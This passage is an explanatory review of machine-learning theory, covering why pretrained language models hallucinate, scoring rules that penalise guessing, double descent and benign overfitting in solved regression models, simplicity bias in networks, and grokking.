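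Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages made no difference in any model. The theorem does not predict these differences, because it implies only that less calibration permits fewer errors. Miao and Kearns report that the method does not reduce accuracy, but this is true only relative to the model just before the repetition, since accuracy on direct questions kept improving without repetition.

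The journal version, published in February 2026, lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so they were judging a test of their own theorem. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the experiments as support and concludes that simple counts from the training data can estimate the hallucination rate of a well-calibrated model. Miao and Kearns did not test this on a large pretrained model, which would require counting facts rather than wordings in trillions of tokens. Kalai and Vempala concede that even measuring this kind of calibration may be infeasible outside artificial settings.

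### Generation without a distribution to match

The minimum rate comes from asking a model to match the distribution of real text. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) drop this requirement. An adversary reveals the valid strings of an unknown language one by one, and the learner has only a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. They prove that for any countable list, some learner eventually produces only new, valid strings, even though identifying the language is often impossible. Suppose the valid strings are the multiples of 4. A learner that settles on "even numbers" will keep producing errors such as 6, and no valid example will ever correct it. A narrower guess, such as the multiples of 8, produces no errors but omits valid strings. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm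 loses breadth in this way, and that they left open whether the loss is necessary. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) reports that two groups have since formalised an inherent trade-off between validity and breadth. Similarly, in the birthday case, a model can avoid errors by never mentioning anyone new.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining. Later training could teach them to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue separately that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability r of being right, guessing scores r points on average and abstaining scores 0, so even guessing a birthday at random, with r = 1/365, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

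They propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

r − (1 − r) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if r is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it is better to abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it is better to answer.

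Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

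The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher at every penalty, though with no penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

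Telling the models the scoring rule did not make them cautious enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows which scoring rules favour a cautious system, but not whether accuracy benchmarks caused the models' overconfidence or whether training under new rules would fix it. The causal claim is plausible because developers compare models by benchmark scores, but it still rests on an argument about incentives.

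### Models that abstain, search or have further training

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the words "must hallucinate" in their paper's title. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial counterexample, a program that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent hallucination, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model would abstain as often as abstentions appear in the text, but it would still guess in the remaining cases.

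Search weakens the prediction in another way. If a model finds a page with someone's birthday, the answer is in its prompt and is no longer random given that prompt. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text then has little bearing on the error rate. The grading argument still applies when a search finds nothing, because accuracy scores reward guessing.

The largest gap is between base models and the assistants people use. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory only loosely, since calibration on four options differs from calibration over everything a model might write. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala argues that post-training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. If so, δ is large for these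 assistants and the theorem guarantees little about them. Their remaining errors need another explanation, such as the grading argument.

### What the theorem does not forecast

The theorem gives a minimum error rate for a whole category of facts, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular birthday is right. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will see more errors than the share of facts that appear only once in the training text suggests.

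The theorem gives only a minimum rate of hallucination, so models can hallucinate more often than it requires, and for some of the best-known kinds of hallucination it requires almost none. Kalai and Vempala reasoned that most published articles appear several times in a large body of text, so calibration doesn't require a model to invent references, but models invented them anyway. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation in May 2025, three popular chatbots each gave a wrong title and a wrong year or university. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of invented references, since a model's parameters have to store many other kinds of information.

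## What exactly solved models show about size, noise and overfitting

An *exactly solved model* is a learning problem simple enough for theorists to calculate the population risk from a formula, once they fix the distribution of the inputs, the rule behind the labels and the training procedure. The formula gives the error itself, whereas the hallucination theorem gives only a minimum for an error rate and the bounds on average loss give only a maximum.

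A VC bound holds for every distribution, so it must cover the worst one. A solved model applies only to the distribution it assumes, but it predicts what typically happens there. When the numbers of examples and parameters are both large, the risk hardly varies from one random training set to the next, so the average risk is a good prediction for a single run. Simon and colleagues compare solved models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about systems they can't.

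### Linear regression with more parameters than examples

Suppose each input x consists of p independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Such inputs are *unstructured*, because they vary equally in every direction. The label y is β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β is a list of p unknown weights whose squares add up to r². The learner estimates these weights from n examples. The loss is the squared error, and the *excess risk* is the population risk minus σ², the error from noise that no model can avoid. The ratio γ = p/n is the number of parameters per example.

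If γ is less than 1, ordinary least squares has a single solution. If γ is greater than 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly, including the noise. *Minimum-norm regression* picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. For the single example x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit. Their sums of squares are 25 and 5, and 5 is the smallest possible for any solution. Gradient descent from zero also finds the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one solution. The preference for small weights is therefore an inductive bias that comes from the training procedure, since the loss has no term for it.

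Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess risk when n and p are both large:

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

The r² term is the error from missing part of the signal. The training inputs span only n of the p directions and give no information about the rest, so the learner loses a share 1 − n/p of the true weights. The σ² terms are the error from fitting noise. Near γ = 1, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the noise there takes very large weights. With many more parameters than examples, the learner can spread the same fit over many small weights.

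The table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5, so a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5. The last column shows the results with a *ridge penalty* (λ times the sum of squared weights) at the best value of λ.

| γ | Missed signal | Damage from noise | Excess risk | Excess risk with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
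| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Without the penalty, the error grows to infinity as γ approaches 1, where the learner can first fit every label, and then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*. The second fall surprised people because classical statistics textbooks show the curve only up to the peak.

The lowest errors are at the top of the table, so it does not show that bigger is better. The second descent ends early, at γ ≈ 1.8, where the excess risk reaches a local minimum of 3.47. The risk then climbs back towards 5 because the learner misses almost all of the signal. If r² is no larger than σ², an overparameterised learner never beats a constant prediction of zero. A well-chosen penalty also removes the peak, and Hastie and colleagues show that tuned ridge regression beats minimum-norm regression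 at every γ in this setting. The peak therefore results from fitting noise without a penalty at the worst possible size.

Comparing sizes in this table is also slightly misleading, because each added parameter comes with a new input that affects the label and so changes the task. Fixing p at 1,000 and varying the amount of data gives a cleaner comparison. Then γ = 2 means 500 examples and γ = 0.9 means about 1,110, so more than doubling the data raises the excess risk from 3.5 to 9.

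Hastie and colleagues do find cases in which size helps. In one, the label depends on some inputs that the learner doesn't see, and adding parameters reveals more of them. If the unseen inputs matter enough, the error can be lowest at some γ above 1, although it still rises again when γ is very large. In another, each input is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables that determine the label, so every extra input provides another reading of the same variables. For natural choices of the settings, the error then keeps falling as γ grows. Whether a larger model does better therefore depends on the structure of the data, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

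### A hidden penalty

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derive these formulas and many others from one idea. They borrow it from physics, where *renormalisation* means absorbing the fine detail of a system into adjusted values of a few parameters. Here the fine detail is the random difference between how inputs vary in the training set and how they vary in the population. After averaging over it, the learner behaves as if it knew the true variation of the inputs but had a larger ridge penalty, κ, in place of λ:

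κ · (1 − (1/n) Σ ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + κ)) = λ

where ηᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i. Each term in the sum is close to 1 if ηᵢ is much larger than κ, and close to 0 if it is much smaller. The learner picks up the signal in the high-variance directions and misses it in the low-variance ones.

For unstructured inputs and no explicit penalty, κ is zero when γ is below 1 and γ − 1 when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, minimum-norm regression therefore acts as if it had an explicit penalty of 1. This explains why it tolerates noise and why it misses half of the signal, since a penalty shrinks the true weights along with the spurious ones.

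The two penalties also connect training error to test error. If both errors include the label noise,

test error ≈ (κ/λ)² × training error

For γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, κ is 0.174 and the ratio of test error to training error is 3.03. In the example with σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the training error is 0.57 and the test error is 1.74. A researcher can estimate κ from the training inputs alone, then use the ratio and the training error to predict the test error without a test set, in a setting where uniform convergence often gives no useful bound. Statisticians have used this estimate, called generalised cross-validation, since the 1970s. Atanasov and colleagues add a short derivation that covers many models at once, and new results for *random-feature models*, in which the inputs pass through a fixed random layer before the trained weights. They find conditions under which the randomness of that layer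 limits accuracy even when features far outnumber examples. In such cases, a larger model helps mainly by averaging out the randomness.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Overfitting is *benign* when a learner fits every noisy label and still predicts nearly as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out in 2020 when this happens in minimum-norm regression. They rank the directions of the input by variance and divide them into a few strong ones and a long tail of weak ones. The tail begins where the remaining variances add up to at least a constant multiple of n times the largest of them. Overfitting is benign if three conditions hold:

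- The total variance, divided by the variance of the strongest direction, is much smaller than n.
- The number of strong directions is much smaller than n.
- The effective number of weak directions, (Σηᵢ)²/Σηᵢ² over the tail, is much larger than n.

One worked example has 10,000 training examples, 100 strong directions of variance 1 that carry all the signal, and a million weak directions of variance 0.001 that carry none. The first two ratios are 0.11 and 0.01, and the tail's effective rank is 100 times n. Solving the equation for κ gives about 0.1. With noise variance σ² = 1 and signal strength r² = 5, noise adds 0.018 to the excess risk and missed signal adds 0.042, for a total of 0.06, even though the model fits all 10,000 noisy labels exactly. An unstructured problem of the same size would have an excess risk of 4.96.

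The noise does little harm because the learner stores it in the weak directions, where a new input hardly overlaps with any particular training input. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier worked the same way. This requires many weak directions. With only 20,000 of them and the same total variance, the damage from noise rises from 0.018 to 1.0.

The overfitting in this example is harmless but not useful, so "benign" is the right word. Someone who knew the 100 strong directions could fit those alone by least squares and get an excess risk of 0.01. Benign overfitting also requires quite delicate conditions. If the variances fall off as a power of their rank steeper than 1/rank, the number of strong directions grows in proportion to n, and the error caused by noise does not vanish however much data the learner has.

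### What the press reported

Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* opens its account of the renormalisation work by mentioning ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to the article, the Harvard team used ridge regression to work out mathematically why AI models often generalise better as they grow. The researchers' own notice, Pehlevan Group's *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026), has a more accurate title.

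The paper solves a class of regression problems. For unstructured inputs, its formula matches the one above, in which error rises with size over most of the overparameterised range. The paper also reports that random fluctuations in the data stabilise learning. These fluctuations supply the hidden penalty, but they also cause the peak at γ = 1. The model has no counterpart to text, a next-token loss or feature learning. The paper helps explain how a very large model can fit noise and still predict well, but why language models generalise as they do remains an open question.

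### Double descent in neural networks

Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that real networks can also show double descent. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels made wrong. Test error fell with width, rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and then fell again. The peak was higher with more wrong labels, and stopping training at the best moment usually removed it. Both observations match the regression model, in which noise causes the peak and a penalty removes it.

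They saw the same shape over training time, as a large network went from being unable to fit its data to fitting them completely. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to translate from German to English. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, much as in the regression with 1,000 parameters above.

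To locate the peak, Nakkiran and colleagues defined *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches an average training error near zero. The peak appears where this complexity equals the number of training examples. The definition covers both width and training time, but measuring it requires training networks, so it is better for describing the peak than for predicting it.

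For language models, double descent probably matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. If tokens and parameters counted as they do in regression, γ in pretraining would be at most 0.005 for the open models discussed earlier, far to the left of the peak. Fine-tuning the same network on a much smaller dataset would put it to the right of the peak.

### Lazy and rich networks

The formulas for regression apply to some neural networks because any smooth function is nearly linear for small changes. If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

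f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each parameter. This is linear regression with ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of the input. Its predictions depend on the gradients only through the products

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

This function is the *neural tangent kernel*, the theoretical form of the table that Litman and Guo track during training. A *kernel* measures similarity between inputs, and a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training inputs.

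A network with two parameters shows when the approximation holds. Let the output be α(ab − 1)x, with a and b both starting at 1, and suppose the right slope is 1. With α = 100, training only has to raise ab to 1.01, so a and b each move to about 1.005. The kernel is proportional to a² + b², which goes from 2 to 2.02. With α = 0.1, ab has to reach 11, so a and b each grow to about 3.3, and a² + b² goes from 2 to 22. Training is called *lazy* when the kernel stays almost constant, as in the first case, and *rich* when it changes substantially, as in the second.

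Real networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three units. With α = 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. The scaling of the final layer has a similar effect in very wide networks. Scaling it by 1/√width makes training lazy, whereas scaling it by 1/width forces the hidden layers to change.

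Theorists have largely solved the lazy case for squared loss. The trained network is a kernel regression, and the formula for κ applies, with the variances ηᵢ taken from the kernel and the data. The architecture determines the kernel and therefore the inductive bias, and researchers can calculate which functions the network learns easily. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to lazy. If this evidence holds up, the solved theory may explain more about fine-tuning than about pretraining.

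A lazy network has no feature learning, and it can need vastly more data as a result. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent numbers and the label is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

except that nobody has told the learner which four numbers matter. A kernel method trained on n examples predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. The labels affect the weights, but the functions are the same whichever four numbers matter. There are 41 billion ways to choose four numbers out of 1,000, and the resulting four-way products are all uncorrelated. Averaged over these choices, n fixed functions can capture at most a share n/41 billion of the product. To capture half of it, any kernel fixed in advance needs more than 20 billion examples.

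A network that learns features can first find the four relevant numbers and then fit a function of those alone. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that a two-layer network can learn a polynomial of degree k that depends on s directions out of d with about

d²s + ds^k

examples. For the function above, this comes to 4.3 million. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the figure is only a rough guide, but the gap grows quickly with d, because the network needs about d² examples and a kernel needs about d⁴. The proof also assumes a simplified training procedure, with one large step for the first layer followed by training of the second. And it needs the terms x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, which reveal the relevant numbers early. A bare four-way product would give the network no such clue.

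### A rule and its exceptions

In all of these models, memorised labels are noise that the learner would do better to ignore. But an English speaker has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also memorise the exception that turns "go" into "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) solves a model in which the learner has to do both.

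The inputs are again lists of independent random numbers. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, but a fraction ε of the examples are "facts" with random labels. The learner isn't told which examples are facts, so during training they are indistinguishable from label noise. Farné and colleagues measure two error rates, one for the rule on new inputs and one for the facts in the training set. Remembering the facts matters only because the second error rate measures it.

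A linear classifier can't do well on both the rule and the facts. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Kernel methods can do better, and for these inputs their performance depends on two numbers: μ₁², the strength of the kernel's linear part, and μ⋆², the strength of its nonlinear part. Two different random inputs with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the nonlinear part is negligible except when the kernel compares an input with itself. The learner therefore uses the linear part to apply the rule to new inputs and the nonlinear part to store the labels of individual examples.

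With squared loss, the ridge penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule is

λ = μ₁² (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. When 10% of the examples are facts, λ and μ⋆² should add up to 0.94μ₁². Either a penalty or the nonlinear part can make up this amount, but a penalty causes the learner to forget facts, and the nonlinear part stores them. A kernel with μ⋆² equal to 0.94μ₁² needs no penalty. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel in this class can. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its error on the rule is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

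Kernels fall further behind the best possible performance as the number of examples grows. Their error on the rule is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, while the best possible error is inversely proportional to the number itself. With 100 times as much data, a kernel's error falls to about a tenth and the best possible error to about a hundredth. This follows from the solution for squared loss, and Farné and colleagues conjecture it from numerical evidence for the hinge loss, another common loss. They leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

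They also tested networks that learn features, on 6,144 images from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels given to 1,228 pictures of cars. With a fixed random layer, the version best at telling cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Training a two-layer network improved both scores. With a four-layer network, the version best at telling cats from dogs also got every car label right.

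This result is encouraging for feature learning, but the theory doesn't predict it, and Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth caused it. The task is also easier than the one in the solved model in one respect. All the facts are cars, so the network can recognise from the picture that the rule doesn't apply, whereas nothing about the word "go" marks it as irregular.

The model covers only facts that appear in the training data, so it doesn't apply to birthdays that no text mentions. It is more relevant to invented references, because Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a cause of them. In the model, a random-feature learner can recall every fact only if it has enough features. A kernel method, which is the infinitely wide limit of that learner, can always recall every fact if its penalty is close to zero. Nobody has done the corresponding calculation for a language model.

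### Regression inside a prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. To study a simple version, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on prompts that listed inputs and labels from a random linear function, followed by one more input whose label the transformer had to predict. On functions that were not in its training data, the transformer was nearly as accurate as least squares.

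Theorists can solve this problem for *linear attention*, a simplified form of the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For a prompt with m examples and a final input x, a reduced version of the model predicts

x · Γ · (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where Γ is a p × p matrix that the model learns in pretraining and then uses for every prompt. Suppose the inputs are unstructured and the prompts are long and free of noise. The average of yᵢxᵢ is then close to the weights β of the function in the prompt, so the prediction is x·Γβ. It is correct if Γ leaves β unchanged.

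Pretraining on k different functions teaches Γ to leave those k sets of weights unchanged. If k is less than p, many matrices do this, and gradient descent from zero finds the one that wipes out every direction the k functions don't span. On a new random function, the model's excess risk is

r²(1 − k/p) for k < p

and zero once k reaches p. This is the missed-signal term from ordinary regression, with training tasks in place of training examples. For inputs of 100 numbers, a model pretrained on 50 functions misses half of the signal in a new one, however many prompts it has seen for each of the 50. A model pretrained on 100 functions misses nothing.

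Lu, Pehlevan, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues solved the model in 2024 for short, noisy prompts and limited pretraining. They found a transition as task diversity increases, from a model that tends to memorise its training tasks to one that learns new tasks from the prompt. The error also shows double descent as the number of pretraining prompts grows.

Raventós and colleagues had already found such a threshold in 2023, in experiments with full transformers. Below it, a transformer treated every prompt as if it came from one of its pretraining tasks, while above it, the transformer behaved much like ridge regression and could handle new tasks. The solved linear model also predicts a threshold, but puts it at eight tasks for inputs of eight numbers, where the experiments found it in the thousands. A full transformer can keep relying on memorised tasks at much higher task counts because it can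 store many tasks separately, which linear attention with a single matrix cannot do. There is no agreed way to count the tasks for a model trained on ordinary text.

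## What kind of simplicity trained networks prefer

The inductive bias of minimum-norm regression is to choose the smallest weights that fit the data. Nobody can describe a deep network's bias so simply. Many researchers suspect that networks are biased towards simple functions, and some have tested this on tasks small enough to list every possible answer. The experiments largely support the idea, but they use different measures of simplicity, and their results differ on how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent.

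### Every yes-or-no function of seven inputs

With seven yes-or-no features, instead of the three in the oatmeal example, there are 128 kinds of input and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) ways to label them. Mathematicians call each labelling a Boolean function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used these functions to measure a network's bias directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

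They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity, K, with a Lempel-Ziv method, a relative of the one used in zip files. The method reads the string from left to right and counts the new patterns it meets. It finds far fewer in a string of 128 zeros than in a string of coin tosses. K is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general.

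Mingard and colleagues then gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved it. If all functions had been equally likely, nearly every result would have looked like coin tosses. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels the fall in probability, so the few simple functions together come up about as often as the many complex ones.

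A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If a function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 110 would together be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 10, and a random network would hardly ever compute a simple function. In their preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues said only that the bias was strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. In the published abstract, they say that it "exactly counteracts" this growth. The measured distribution is nearly flat, so the preprint's wording fits the evidence better.

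They altered the bias to find out whether it causes good generalisation. Their network applied the S-shaped function tanh at each unit, and in such networks larger random starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They trained versions with starting weights of scale 1 and scale 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until each version predicted every training label correctly, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the test.

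The version with small starting weights generalised much better on simple targets, but both versions did badly on very complex ones. The version with large starting weights was still strongly biased by ordinary standards, since its most probable functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, so it tended to return a function more complex than the target, while the other version usually returned a simpler one.

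Mingard and colleagues used a short formula to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks find. They multiplied how often random networks produce functions of each complexity by the probability that such functions fit the training data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so with 10% errors and 64 examples the probability is 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001. The predictions closely matched the trained networks for several targets and amounts of data. The formula does not include the optimiser, so for these small tasks the architecture and the data account for most of the behaviour.

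However, increasing the scale of the starting weights changes more than the bias. It also makes small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which affects how training proceeds. Larger starting weights and more layers also made generalisation worse on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. These tasks are too large for the formula, so the only evidence that the same explanation applies to them is that the results are similar.

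### Why simple functions take up more room

Suppose a large network contains a small one that already fits the data. If the outgoing weights of the spare units are close to zero, their incoming weights hardly affect the output, so a very large region of the large network's parameter space computes nearly the same function as the small network. A function that needs every unit has no spare units whose weights can vary this freely.

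Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this into a theorem about a learner with no preference for simplicity at all. It picks its parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. The networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fit with a network of width W and depth D has an error of at most about

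wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million parameters, and a VC bound would need at least millions of examples.

The bound still grows with W, so it cannot explain why wider networks often generalise better. It is also weak when labels are noisy. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is of order Wε, so for a width of 1,000 the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

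### Architectures without the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested whether neural networks in general have this bias. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and treated the outputs as an image. They scored the image's complexity by how much high-frequency detail it contained, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compressed. The three scores were closely correlated.

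ReLU networks with random weights almost always computed smooth, simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine in place of ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, made the functions simpler in every network. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity, stopped large weights from raising complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does in a transformer, increased complexity. Width had no effect. Transformers with random weights produced simple sequences, and their bias towards simplicity also changed with their components.

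Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was useless in practice. This is good evidence that gradient descent alone does not produce the simplicity bias. The usual bias is also not always helpful. On modular arithmetic, where neighbouring inputs have very different answers, networks biased towards complex functions can do better.

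### Random guessing against gradient descent

If generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, a network found by randomly guessing its parameters should generalise about as well as a trained one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew random parameters repeatedly until a network got every training example right. On small training sets, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent.

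Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of that match to a poor choice of starting weights. In their comparison on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy and guessing reached 82.8% when the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every example correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients vanish, and training stops with some examples barely on the correct side of the boundary. The scale of the weights does not affect the accuracy of guessing, because rescaling a layer in a ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not which one is largest.

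Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of labels grows, because a random function fits 16 two-valued labels with a probability of 1 in 65,536, and 32 labels with a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images in ten classes by estimating how many networks fit the training images instead. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited often. The walk can therefore reach very rare networks, though some runs took more than 600 hours. The table gives test accuracy in percent for their basic network. "Random" is the accuracy of a typical network that fits every training image.

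| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data grow. This holds for most of the networks they tested when the advantage is measured in percentage points, but the trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. On digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

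These results therefore partly support both sides. A typical random fit to 600 digits is right 75% of the time, when guessing would score 10%, and only the architecture and the data can explain that. Networks trained by gradient descent make half as many errors. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why networks generalise at all, but they also suspect that biases from the optimiser account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

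### The penalty on curvature

One of these biases comes from the size of the optimiser's steps. For a loss of ½Sx², with a single parameter x and curvature S, a gradient step with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηS)x. With η = 0.01 and S = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and x moves further away with every step. The steps converge only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

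In a network, the *sharpness* is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. Earlier experiments had found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, although a simple calculation suggests that training should break down. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why it does not. When the parameters swing by a distance x along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S. The ordinary effects of swings to the left and right cancel, but x² is positive on both sides, so the extra term adds up. Each step then moves slightly towards lower sharpness. Averaged over the swings, the parameters w follow

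dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at its limit, so there is nothing to tune. The equation, extended to several sharp directions at once, accurately predicted long training runs on several practical architectures. Simon and colleagues count the effect among their evidence that a theory of training is emerging. The derivation is informal, and it covers only training on the full dataset at every step, though training on batches shows similar behaviour.

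Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 thus halves the highest sharpness that training can sustain, from 200 to 100. This need not make the learned function simpler, because sometimes the lower limit only rules out some of the parameter settings that make identical predictions. Consider again a network that computes abx, and suppose that the right slope is 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, but with squared loss and inputs of variance 1 their sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first but not the second. Researchers still dispute whether low sharpness causes good generalisation.

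### Grokking

A network can also reach a general solution long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2022 and named it *grokking*. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In one task, a network fitted its training examples within about 1,000 steps but took nearly a million steps to do as well on held-out ones.

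Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained it on 30% of all sums of two numbers modulo 113. The trained network represented each number by sines and cosines and used trigonometric identities to add the numbers, much as one adds angles on a dial. This mechanism grew steadily in the weights well before test accuracy improved, and accuracy jumped only as the memorised answers disappeared.

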